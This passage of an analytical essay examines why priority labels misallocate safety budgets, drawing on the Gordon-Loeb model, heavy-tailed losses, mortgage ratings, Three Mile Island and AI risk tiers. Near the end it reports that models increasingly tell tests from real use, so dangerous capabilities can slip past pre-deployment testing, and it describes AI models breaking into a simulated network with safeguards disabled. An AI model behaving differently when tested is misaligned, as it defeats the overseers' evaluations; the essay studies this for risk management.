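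Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built diminishing returns into a model of how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information. An attack succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra, and with probability S(z, v) if it spends z. Each further dollar lowers that probability, but by less than the dollar before. If L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one, the firm should choose z to maximize:

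[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article on the model, states the resulting rule that spending should continue until the expected benefit of another dollar equals its cost.

Gordon and Loeb's model implies that the most exposed information shouldn't always be protected first. They found that, under plausible assumptions, a firm should concentrate on information of middling vulnerability, because the most vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. Suppose an attack is certain, a successful one would cost the firm $10 million, and spending $100,000 squares the probability of success. If that probability starts at 50%, it falls to 25%, and the expected loss falls by $2.5 million. If it starts at 99%, a label based on exposure would give it higher priority, but the probability falls only to about 98%, and the $99,000 reduction in expected loss doesn't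 cover the expense.

Gordon and Loeb also showed that, for two broad classes of the function S, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends this ceiling to controls on AI agents and cites elaborate review of low-stakes actions as an example of misplaced spending. The example is sensible, but the ceiling doesn't apply to the most serious AI risks, because Gordon and Loeb assumed a firm that cares only about average losses and explicitly excluded catastrophic ones.

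Costs can also rise as a team does more of the same thing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI developer that can take extra computing power for safety research either from its customers or from its research on more capable models. Customers lose more with each further unit taken from them because they have less left, so the source with the smaller loss depends on how much the developer has already taken. If customers may lose up to 11.5% of their services during the period of rapid progress, taking from them causes the smaller loss in the model as long as they would get more than 63.5% of the computing power once that period ends. If they may lose up to 34.5%, taking from capability research always causes the smaller loss. The numbers depend on a scenario built from judgements about risk, but a fixed instruction to take from one source first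 would go wrong for the same reason as a rule to finish all controls labelled High first.

Returns on a control don't always diminish. If ten servers hold copies of a model's weights and a thief can find the unprotected one, securing nine may achieve almost nothing, and securing the tenth brings nearly all the benefit. A team should either complete a control like that or not start it, and the rule to finish High first will at least stop the team from spreading its money across several half-built defences. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that security spending often comes in indivisible pieces and defend their smooth curve as a reasonable first approximation.

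### When label order does little harm

If all the controls cost the same, buying the most beneficial ones first works best. Suppose A, B, C and D each cost 5. A budget of 10 covers two, and the best pair is A and B, which removes 68. A team that follows the labels will buy A and then one of the two Moderate controls. At worst, it picks C and removes 64.

Label order can still work when costs differ, as long as costs vary less than benefits do. A High control is better value than a Moderate one if the ratio of their benefits is greater than the ratio of their costs. A is worse value than B because it removes about 1.4 times as much risk but costs twice as much. If every High control removed at least ten times as much risk as any Moderate one and cost no more than ten times as much, label order would never put a High control ahead of a better-value Moderate one. Some AI controls may well meet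 this condition, because the harms they address range from embarrassing errors to mass casualties. But a control that removes only a small part of a huge risk may not, because the condition depends on how much risk the control removes.

A large budget also reduces the waste, because most of the list gets funded in any order. In Pannell and Gibson's simulation, the loss from ignoring cost fell from 35% with the tightest budget to 9% when the budget covered 40% of the total. Real conservation programmes often have budgets towards the tight end of that range. For example, one Australian programme funded about 5% of the projects proposed to it in 2009.

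When controls are all small, they fit easily into the budget, so ranking them by benefit per cost comes close to the best plan. Label order can still do much worse because it ignores cost. Suppose a list has 50 High controls that each cost 2 and remove 10 units of risk, and 100 Moderate controls that each cost 1 and remove 8. With a budget of 100, no control costs more than 2% of the budget, but label order buys all the High controls and removes 500 units, while buying all the Moderate ones would remove 800.

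Small controls do make label order safe if the labels already reflect benefit per cost. The team then funds all the High controls and some of the Moderate ones, and it can go wrong only in choosing among the Moderate ones. Suppose High means removing more than $12 of expected loss per dollar and Moderate means $6 to $12. A team with $1 million spends $600,000 to fund every High control and the remaining $400,000 on Moderate ones. In the worst case, it picks Moderate controls that remove $6 per dollar when others would have removed $12. It then removes $2.4 million less expected loss than the best choice, which would have removed at least $12 million, so the shortfall is at most 20%. Narrower bands would reduce that limit. NIST's labels don't work this way, since the draft says they don't reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve.

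## How severity ratings hide rare, extreme losses

The earlier budget examples gave each control a known benefit, but most of the benefit of a control against catastrophe may come from preventing losses so rare that nobody has seen one. A severity scale usually puts all of these losses into a top category with no upper limit. In Thomas and colleagues' drilling example, the top category began at $20 million. A blowout had the largest expected loss of the three risks at its assumed cost of $50 million, but would have had the smallest at a cost of $22 million.

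### Heavy tails

Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from rare, extreme losses. How much it matters depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Losses from some kinds of disaster have a heavy tail, and a single event can cause more loss than all the earlier ones combined.

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Among losses above a threshold u, the share that exceed some larger amount x is:

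P(X > x) = (u/x)ᵃ

A lower exponent a means a heavier tail. Losses above $20 million are an eighth as common as losses above $10 million if a is 3, and half as common if a is 1.

The mean loss above the threshold is u plus the average excess over u. Integrating the formula from u to infinity gives an average excess of u/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1, so the mean is:

u + u/(a − 1) = a·u/(a − 1)

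With a threshold of $10 million, four different tails look like this:

| Exponent a | Median loss | Share of losses above $1 billion | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $12.6 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | $15 million |
| 1.5 | $15.9 million | 1 in 1,000 | $30 million |
| 1.1 | $18.8 million | about 1 in 160 | $110 million |
| 1 | $20 million | 1 in 100 | infinite |

A scale whose top category is "over $10 million" gives all four losses the same rating. A category's upper bound normally limits range compression, but this category has no upper bound, so the losses it groups together can differ by any amount.

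An industry may not be able to see the difference from experience either, because the median losses are so close. With a = 1.1, losses above $1 billion account for 63% of the expected loss from this category, but an industry that had already suffered 50 losses above $10 million would still have a 73% chance of never having had one above $1 billion. Its average loss to date would probably be misleadingly low.

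Actual losses are finite, so an infinite mean implies in practice that the estimated mean depends on where the analyst sets the ceiling. With a = 1, counting every loss above $1 billion as $1 billion gives a mean of $56 million. Raising the ceiling to $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, increases the mean to $171 million. The ceiling matters far more for exponents below 1.

Adding another severity level only partly solves the problem. If a new top category starts at $100 million, the mean losses within it are $300 million for a = 1.5 and $1.1 billion for a = 1.1, in the same proportion as before. Fewer losses fall into the new category, but those that do still get the same rating regardless of size.

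Even where data exist, analysts disagree about how heavy a tail is. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per data breach, which would make the mean infinite. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, fitted another record of breaches with a lognormal distribution, which also has a long tail but always has a finite mean. Both teams had many real events to study, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

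### Two controls and an unknown exponent

Suppose a company can afford one of two controls, each costing $1 million a year. A misuse filter would stop 100 small incidents a year at about $20,000 each, which removes $2 million of expected loss. Better protection for the model weights would cut the yearly chance of a loss above $10 million by five percentage points. If those losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a = 1.5, the protection removes $1.5 million of expected loss, so the filter is the better buy. The protection becomes the better buy when a is below 4/3, and at a = 1.1 it removes $5.5 million.

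A label based on likelihood and severity ratings can't reflect that change. On the NHS trust's grid, weight theft and frequent small errors got the same rating, so these two controls could well share a label. A panel impressed by the filter's hundred visible successes a year might rank the filter first, and would be right only if the tail is fairly thin.

An open-ended top category most undervalues controls that limit the size of a disaster. For example, an emergency procedure might stop any loss from growing past $100 million. The worst case is "over $10 million" with or without the procedure, so the severity rating doesn't change. But the procedure reduces the category's expected loss by 21% if a = 1.5, and by 72% if a = 1.1. A control that halves the frequency of such losses reduces it by 50% in both cases, and a likelihood rating might show that reduction.

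### AAA mortgage securities

The best-documented case of a label hiding rare, extreme losses comes from finance. Credit rating agencies grade bonds on an ordinal scale of letters, with AAA for the safest. S&P's grades mainly reflected how likely a bond was to default. Moody's grades were meant to reflect expected loss, which also depends on how much investors would get back.

Neither measure showed when the losses would come, so an investor who compared only letter ratings would have missed the timing. In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009), Coval, Jurek and Stafford argued that many securities built out of loans were likely to default only in a severe economic downturn, when investors could least afford the losses.

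To create these securities, a bank pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, so the top layer lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. The top layer's safety therefore depended on how likely borrowers were to default together.

In a simplified pool of 100 loans, each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss to the top layer is about 1 in 50 million. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance of a housing slump, and that each loan's chance of default is 30% in a slump and 4.5% otherwise. Each loan still has about a 5% chance of default overall, but the top layer's chance of a loss is now about 1 in 50.

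The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, examined how Moody's rated mortgage-related securities in its 2011 *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*. Moody's model for mortgage pools put little weight on a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. The agency had no model specific to subprime loans, those to riskier borrowers, until late 2006, after it had already rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. For collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), many of which repackaged the lower layers of mortgage securities into new layers, Moody's had too little default data to estimate correlations and relied on judgement instead.

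In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Coval, Jurek and Stafford used simulations to show that repackaging bonds into new securities magnifies the effect of mistakes about default rates or correlations. Mistakes too small to matter much for an ordinary bond could make the new securities' ratings badly wrong. Repackaging those securities again made the ratings even more sensitive to mistakes.

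Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Commission. But a downgrade isn't a loss, and some AAA securities held up fairly well while others collapsed. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in the working paper *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA mortgage securities issued up to 2008 without government backing had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. By contrast, about 28% of AAA-rated CDOs defaulted, although S&P had put their chance of defaulting within five years at 0.12%, as Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Cordell, Huang and Williams (2011), in *Collateral Damage*, estimated write-downs of $420 billion on $641 billion of CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities, counting all layers.

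The agencies replied that their ratings were opinions about credit quality, not guarantees or predictions of market prices, and that the housing collapse was far outside recent experience. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told a congressional committee in October 2008 that the historical data and assumptions behind the ratings had significantly underestimated what followed. This partly excuses the agencies' forecasts, since few forecasters expected house prices to fall so far across the whole country. It is a weaker defence of the AAA label, because investors could not tell from the label that a CDO's rating depended so heavily on one assumption about house prices.

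The letter grades were only part of the problem. Issuers chose and paid the rating agencies, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Nobody pays NIST for a High label, so the agencies' incentives were closer to those of an AI developer that rates its own models.

### Risk tiers for AI

Many AI developers sort their models into tiers that determine which safeguards they apply. Most of these tiers depend on what tests show a model can do, so they classify models by capability rather than by the losses they could cause.

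A group that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened in 2025 proposed risk tiers closer to expected loss. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends defining each tier as an "X% chance of Y harm" wherever analysts can estimate both, with harm counted in lives, dollars or another unit. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. A developer could then choose the cheapest mix of safeguards that brings a system down to an acceptable tier. In the paper's made-up illustration, a new technique for making a model refuse harmful requests cuts successful misuse by 10% and costs $500,000, information that priority labels lack.

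The proposal improves on adjectives, but one probability and one loss threshold don't determine the shape of the tail. A 1% chance of a loss above $10 million is compatible with every row of the Pareto table. Adding the chance of a loss above $100 million to the tier would narrow the possibilities considerably. That chance would be about 3 in 10,000 if a = 1.5 and about 8 in 10,000 if a = 1.1.

Because measurement will be imperfect, Caputo and colleagues want a safety buffer at each tier boundary, with larger buffers higher up, so that borderline systems don't end up in too low a tier. Where the error bars are too wide, they suggest basing tiers on scenarios, or on capabilities as a last resort. In the scenario version, the full disaster marks the top tier and partial versions mark lower ones.

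They think cyber is a good place to start quantifying risk, partly because attackers will exploit weak systems before hardened ones, so minor harms should give warning of major ones. Minor harms do seem likely to come first, but if losses are heavy-tailed, a long run of them is little help in predicting how large the worst loss will be.

Developers' published policies fell far short of this standard at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. No company stated its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that bypass the safeguards)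 succeeding less than 1% of the time.

Some companies did put a number on severity. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. But such thresholds are floors, so like "over $10 million", they don't distinguish losses just above the threshold from far larger ones.

The review measures what companies wrote down, and some may do better in private. It also isn't independent of the Oxford proposal, because Campos, Murray and Papadatos worked on both documents, and the scoring criteria come from a framework that Campos and others had published earlier. A low score therefore partly reflects how far a company's policy differs from one school of risk management. But anyone can check the policies and see that they don't state probabilities.

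### OpenAI's Critical tier

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition sets only a minimum, and the framework's description of the Critical tier for biology mentions the possibility of millions of deaths.

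In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Any model more capable than this gets the same rating.

In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra. A month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first at that level, and set out plans to release Astra with stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

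The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had passed a security review and in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

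| Model | OpenAI's cyber tier | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The labels captured the most important difference, since the High model always failed and the Critical models always succeeded. But they don't show that the newer Critical model did the same job in a little over a third of the time and for about 40% of the cost. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore attempt roughly two and a half times as many break-ins. A better model that did the job for $5 would also be labeled Critical.

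Cost per break-in is only a proxy for harm, and the test conditions favored the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, unlike the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

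The Institute judged that its results supported the Critical rating for both models. A separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more reserved. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The evaluators probably used different targets and defined "hardened" differently. The Critical rating alone does not show this disagreement.

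Besides assigning a tier, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI can demand stronger safeguards for a more dangerous model within the same tier. It is hard to judge how much stronger they should be, and the framework sets no scale for weighing fewer failures against greater damage from each one. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But if a successful misuse of Astra did ten times as much damage on average, and people attempted misuse equally often, the expected loss after refusals would still have about doubled. These figures don't describe the total risk, because other safeguards, including classifiers and monitoring, also operate behind the refusals.

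Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the scheme may change. A tier above Critical would separate today's models from more dangerous ones for a while, but it would need an upper limit, or at least estimates at several levels of harm, to avoid the same problem.

### Whether tail estimates are too uncertain to use

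Many people who work on AI risk would reply that nobody can supply the numbers. Whether the mean loss was $30 million or $110 million depended on whether the chance of a very large loss was 3 or 8 in 10,000, and no expert can tell those probabilities apart for an AI system that doesn't exist yet. The credit ratings strengthen this objection, because the letters were based on numbers, and a figure like 0.12% probably made investors more confident than an honest "we don't know" would have.

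This is a good argument against publishing one precise estimate, but not against considering the tail at all, because a rough range is sometimes enough to make the decision. Suppose a team choosing between the filter and the weight protection knows only that the exponent is between 1.1 and 1.5, and is unsure how much the protection would cut the yearly chance of a large loss. If the cut is less than 1.8 percentage points, the filter is better even with the heaviest tail in that range, and if it is more than 6.7 points, the protection is better even with the lightest. The team needs to know more about the tail only if the cut is between those values.

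Uncertainty about how heavy the tail is also raises the expected loss. If a team thinks exponents of 1.1 and 1.5 are equally likely, its expected loss is the average of $110 million and $30 million, which is $70 million. Using the middle exponent, 1.3, would give only $43 million. A team that sets the tail aside until the evidence improves will therefore usually underrate controls against catastrophe.

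The reply does hold in the extreme case. If the team gives any real weight to an exponent of 1 or less, the mean depends on the assumed ceiling, and a high enough ceiling will make almost any control against catastrophe look better than the filter. The result then mostly reflects the choice of ceiling. The team could instead limit the chance of exceeding some level of harm and look for the cheapest way to stay under that limit, although it would still have to estimate the chance. Or it could require a few protections outright. Caputo and colleagues suggest that security against the theft of model weights might be worth mandating regardless of cost, and a plain label such as "required" is enough for a rule like that.

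## How labels miss the interactions between controls

The knapsack calculation added up the benefits of the controls as if each would remove the same expected loss whatever else a team had bought. Priority labels rest on the same assumption, because a guide gives each control one label regardless of which others a reader already has. But some controls do nothing unless another is also in place, and some add little because another already stops the same events.

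### Prerequisites, complements and substitutes

Anomaly monitoring software searches activity logs for unusual patterns, such as an employee's account copying model weights at three in the morning, so it can't work without logging. Suppose a guide marks monitoring High because it catches intruders, and logging Foundational because it is routine. A company that follows these labels will install monitoring first and catch no intruders with it until it also sets up logging.

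Some invented figures show what this does to the value of each control:

| Controls in place | Yearly cost | Yearly fall in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logging only | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Monitoring only | $0.9 million | none |
| Both | $1.2 million | $3.0 million |

Logging has a small value by itself, since investigators can use the records after an incident. The pair removes $2.8 million more than the two controls would remove separately. If R is the fall in expected loss, the interaction between controls a and b is:

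R(a and b) − R(a) − R(b)

Two controls are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if they are worth less. The knapsack calculation assumed that the values add. A prerequisite is the extreme case of a complement, as with logging and monitoring, since monitoring is worth nothing without logging.

The extra $2.8 million can't be correctly assigned to either control, because the value of each depends on whether the company already has the other. Monitoring adds $2.8 million if the company already has logs, and logging adds $3.0 million if it already has monitoring. A company with neither would get almost nothing from buying just one, so a single label can't be right for all three companies.

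Adding a cost column doesn't solve this. A team that assesses the controls one at a time will find that logging costs more than it saves and that monitoring saves nothing. It will reject both, even though together they save two and a half times what they cost. To find the best plan, the team has to list the pair as a separate item.

Substitutes cause the opposite error. Suppose misuse of a model costs a company $10 million a year, and two filters would each block 90% of it. Either filter alone removes $9 million. If their errors are independent, adding the other removes only $0.9 million more. At $1 million each, the first filter is an excellent purchase and the second is a poor one, but both would deserve the same label.

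Labelling a control therefore requires an assumption, at least an implicit one, about which other controls the reader already has. If the assumption is none, monitoring looks useless and both filters look essential. If it is all of them, monitoring looks valuable and each filter looks almost redundant, so a reader who has neither filter might install neither. NIST's draft leans towards the second assumption. It avoids the mistake in the logging example but contains a similar one about credentials and authentication, which the fourth level that NIST considered could have prevented.

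Prerequisites are the easiest interaction to record, because a one-line note such as "needs log records" is enough and nobody has to estimate losses. Other interactions are harder to list, since the draft's 106 outcomes form 5,565 pairs, before counting groups of three or more. Most of those pairs probably interact too weakly to matter. An engineer could usually identify the strong interactions in an afternoon, and a team that recorded only those would avoid the worst choices of controls.

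### Controls that fail together

Two filters provide even less protection together if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful events. If their failures are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%.

Now suppose that some shared cause defeats both filters in 5% of events. Perhaps the same company trained them on the same examples, and neither has seen a certain kind of request. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so it must fail for reasons of its own in about 5.3% of the other events (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The share of events that get past both is then:

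0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

Out of 1,000 harmful events, 100 get past the first of two filters. The second stops 90 of those if the filters fail independently, but only 47 if they share a weakness. A team that multiplied the two error rates would expect 10 events to get through both filters, but with a shared weakness, 53 would. This is common-cause failure, like the housing slump that made separate mortgages default together.

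More filters of the same kind barely help. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use an example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is still 10%, and the team would have done better with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. The 5% shared cause gives results between these extremes:

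| Number of controls | Independent failures | Shared cause in 5% of events | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% | 10% |

The middle column never falls below 5%, however many controls the team adds. To go lower, the team needs a control that the shared cause doesn't affect. For example, a review by human staff might miss half of all harmful events, but independently of the filters. Adding this review to the two filters would cut the share of harmful events that get through from 5.26% to 2.63%, while adding a third filter of the original kind would cut it only to 5.01%. The review would therefore stop more than ten times as many extra events, although anyone who rated the controls separately would put the filter, which catches 90% of harmful events, well above the review, which catches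 50%.

A company can easily measure some of this overlap by running the same 1,000 harmful test requests through both filters. About ten requests missed by both would suggest that the filters fail independently, and about 50 would suggest a shared weakness. Testing each filter on different requests would give the same two error rates but no information about the overlap. But a test can reveal only the shared causes it includes, so this one won't show that both filters stop working when one cloud account expires.

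### Two valves at Three Mile Island

A label that ignored interactions contributed to the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant. Early on 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

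A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They believed that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply that was replacing the water escaping through the valve, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, reported in October 1979. It found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, concentrated its design reviews on equipment labelled "safety-related". Other equipment didn't have to meet the NRC's design criteria or have a backup, and NRC inspectors did not ordinarily look at it. The Kemeny Commission also found that there were no precise criteria for the label. Each plant's owner proposed a list of equipment to label, and the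 NRC approved it.

The list for Three Mile Island left out both the relief valve and the block valve behind it, each because the other was there. Operators could close the block valve if the relief valve stuck.

Together, the two exemptions left both valves outside the class that got careful review. Each exemption is sensible on its own, since a stuck relief valve is a nuisance if the block valve is sure to work, and the block valve is unnecessary if the relief valve is sure to work. The mistake was to rate every control as if all the others were in place.

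The block valve worked. When an operator closed it, more than two hours into the accident, the leak stopped. But without a reliable way to tell that the relief valve was open, the operators had no reason to use the backup. The block valve depended on the position indicator in the same way that monitoring depends on logs.

The accident also included a common-cause failure. Three emergency pumps started automatically when the main ones stopped, but closed valves on both supply lines kept water from reaching the steam generators for eight minutes. The valves had apparently been closed since a maintenance test two days earlier. Having three pumps didn't help, because the same mistake blocked the water from all of them. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the delay did not significantly change the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion.

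The commission attributed the accident far more to poor training, a confusing control room and the complacency of both the industry and the regulator than to the label. A "safety-related" label might have led someone to fit a better indicator, or only produced more paperwork for the same valve. The case is good evidence that a label can be wrong in this way and still pass a regulator's review, but weaker evidence about how much harm such errors do.

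### Sorting the equipment again

The original label came from what the NRC calls a deterministic approach, in which engineers assumed a fixed set of accidents, such as a broken pipe, and labelled the equipment needed to cope with them. A probabilistic risk assessment instead estimates how often each kind of accident might begin and how reliably the plant's systems would respond, including the chance that several fail from the same cause. *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), which explains a new NRC rule, says that the agency used such methods only in specialized areas until the Three Mile Island accident, and that the main investigations of it recommended using them more widely.

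The new rule, known as 10 CFR 50.69, appeared 25 years after the accident. It lets a plant's owner keep the old label but add a judgement of how much each item really matters, which gives four classes:

| Class | Old label | Importance to safety | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Safety-related | Significant | Keeps its special requirements; the owner also checks that it performs as the analysis assumes |
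| RISC-2 | Not safety-related | Significant | Gets the same check on performance |
| RISC-3 | Safety-related | Low | Loses many special requirements but must still work |
| RISC-4 | Not safety-related | Low | No new requirements |

The old label was right about the equipment in RISC-1 and RISC-4 (RISC stands for "risk-informed safety class"). It missed the equipment in RISC-2, which could include a relief valve like the one at Three Mile Island. Equipment in RISC-3 got expensive treatment for little benefit.

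Several parts of the rule deal with interactions. *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an owner to sort whole systems rather than selected parts. A function counts as significant if losing it could seriously harm defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. A panel of experts makes the decision, and its members must know about risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation and two kinds of engineering. The owner must show that relaxing the requirements for all the RISC-3 equipment would raise the risk of core damage only slightly, taking account of failures that share a common cause. The owner must then review the classes at least once every two refuelling outages.

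The check on the combined effect is needed because the NRC describes RISC-3 equipment as having low *individual* safety significance. One of two identical pumps may matter little because the other can take over. But if a plant buys cheaper parts for both and tests them less often, the same defect can disable both. The two valves posed the same problem, and the rule permits the lower class only after someone has assessed both pumps together.

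Even good numbers can mislead risk analysts about how controls interact. One standard measure is risk achievement worth, the factor by which the estimated risk rises if a component is assumed to have failed. For the two independent filters, removing one raises the share of events that get through from 1% to 10%, a factor of 10. With the shared weakness, removing one raises it from 5.26% to 10%, a factor of only 1.9. The weakness therefore makes each filter look less important even though it makes the pair less safe. Analysts can see the problem if they assume that both filters have failed together, which raises the share from 5.26% to 100%, a factor of 19. STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Proposed Amendment to UFSAR Section 13.7 for Assessment of Risk Significance* asked the NRC to let the company, which operates the South Texas Project nuclear plant, use separate criteria for the risk achievement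 worth of common-cause failures.

### What the plants found

South Texas tried the idea before the rule existed. In 1997 the NRC let it reduce quality-assurance work on parts that mattered little to safety, and the plant's staff judged that many safety-related parts qualified. The plant didn't get the savings it expected, because replacement parts still had to meet separate requirements on earthquakes, harsh conditions and engineering codes that also came with the old label. Dropping one requirement achieved little while the others remained. In 2001 the NRC exempted the plant from many of them at once.

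NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69* lists what some parts cost with and without the label, using figures from the South Texas plant and the older Surry plant.

| Part | Plant | Safety-related price | Ordinary price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flow guides for a valve | South Texas | $34,000 | $842 |
| 1-inch vent or drain valve | South Texas | $2,400 | $500 |
| 3-inch gate valve | Surry | $7,000 | $130 |
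| 20-inch butterfly valve | Surry | $30,000 | $5,000 |

The ordinary flow guides were identical to the ones that cost 40 times as much. The plant paid the difference for extra assurance that the guides would work, which is worth a lot for some parts and very little for others.

By April 2002, South Texas had also saved an estimated $300,000 in labour and $60,000 in parts by doing less preventive maintenance on low-importance equipment. It had predicted total savings of several million dollars a year. The NRC treated that as an upper limit for the industry, because the plant has three sets of safety equipment where others have fewer. A group of Westinghouse reactor owners estimated that sorting 12 systems at a single-reactor plant would cost $2.4 million over three years and save about $1.1 million a year.

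Nuclear plants regularly tested the valves of the containment, the strong building around a reactor, for small leaks. Most of the risk to the public comes from accidents in which the containment breaks or radioactive material bypasses it, and a slightly leaky valve makes no difference in those accidents. The NRC cites an industry study of one type of plant in which testing valves every ten years instead of every two raised the estimated risk by less than 0.1%. The tests' low value becomes clear only from an analysis of the whole plant, because a study of the tests alone would show that they find leaks, which can make them look like an obvious priority.

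These findings show that the old label led owners to spend money on equipment that did little for safety. But they are mostly about savings, which don't by themselves show that safety improved. The NRC expected owners and its own staff to pay more attention to the equipment that mattered, and thought the new checks on RISC-2 equipment might improve safety, but its analysis doesn't measure how much the redirected effort reduced risk. The savings estimates also came from companies that wanted the rule.

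An AI company couldn't copy this approach in full. Reactor designs change slowly, and operators have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that rapid technical change has left the AI field without a stable scientific consensus. It also finds that the use of established risk methods for the most advanced AI is still limited, although a few researchers have adapted some from nuclear power and aviation. But some of the most useful steps don't require failure rates. A team can sort all of a system's controls together, map how they depend on each other, and look for any single event that would disable several of them.

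### Layers of AI safeguards

Dung and Mai point out that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to defence in depth, the layering of controls, when describing their approach to safety. Ziosi and colleagues organize mitigations into four levels: the data used for training, the model itself, the system built around it, and the wider ecosystem. Spreading controls across those levels probably helps to make them independent, but doesn't guarantee it. A company might use the same list of dangerous topics to clean its training data, train its model to refuse, and build its filters. A topic missing from the list would then get through at three levels.

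Safety standards sometimes set a goal such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life", an example from Ziosi and colleagues. Whether two copies of the same filter meet that goal depends on whether a shared flaw counts as one failure or two. The NRC notes that probabilistic analysis goes beyond the single-failure requirements of its older approach.

Testing before release is a likely reason for several AI safety controls to fail together. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Three of the eight measures that experts put first in the survey by Uuk and colleagues were risk assessments before deployment, external assessment of a company's testing, and third-party audits before deployment. These measures have some separate strengths, since an outside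 auditor has less reason to excuse a bad result. But if all three rely on the same kind of test, a model that behaves differently when tested could defeat all of them.

The problem can also affect safeguards that are not tests. Under an if-then commitment, a developer adds stronger protections only if a test triggers them, so if the test misses a danger, the protections are not added either. A developer can weaken this dependence by adding the protections unless testing shows they are unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This approach provides protection when a test is inconclusive, but a falsely reassuring result would still weaken it.

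Dung and Mai made the most direct attempt to work out which AI safety methods fail together. They took seven alignment techniques, which are ways of training or altering a model so that it doesn't cause harm, and asked whether each might fail under seven conditions:

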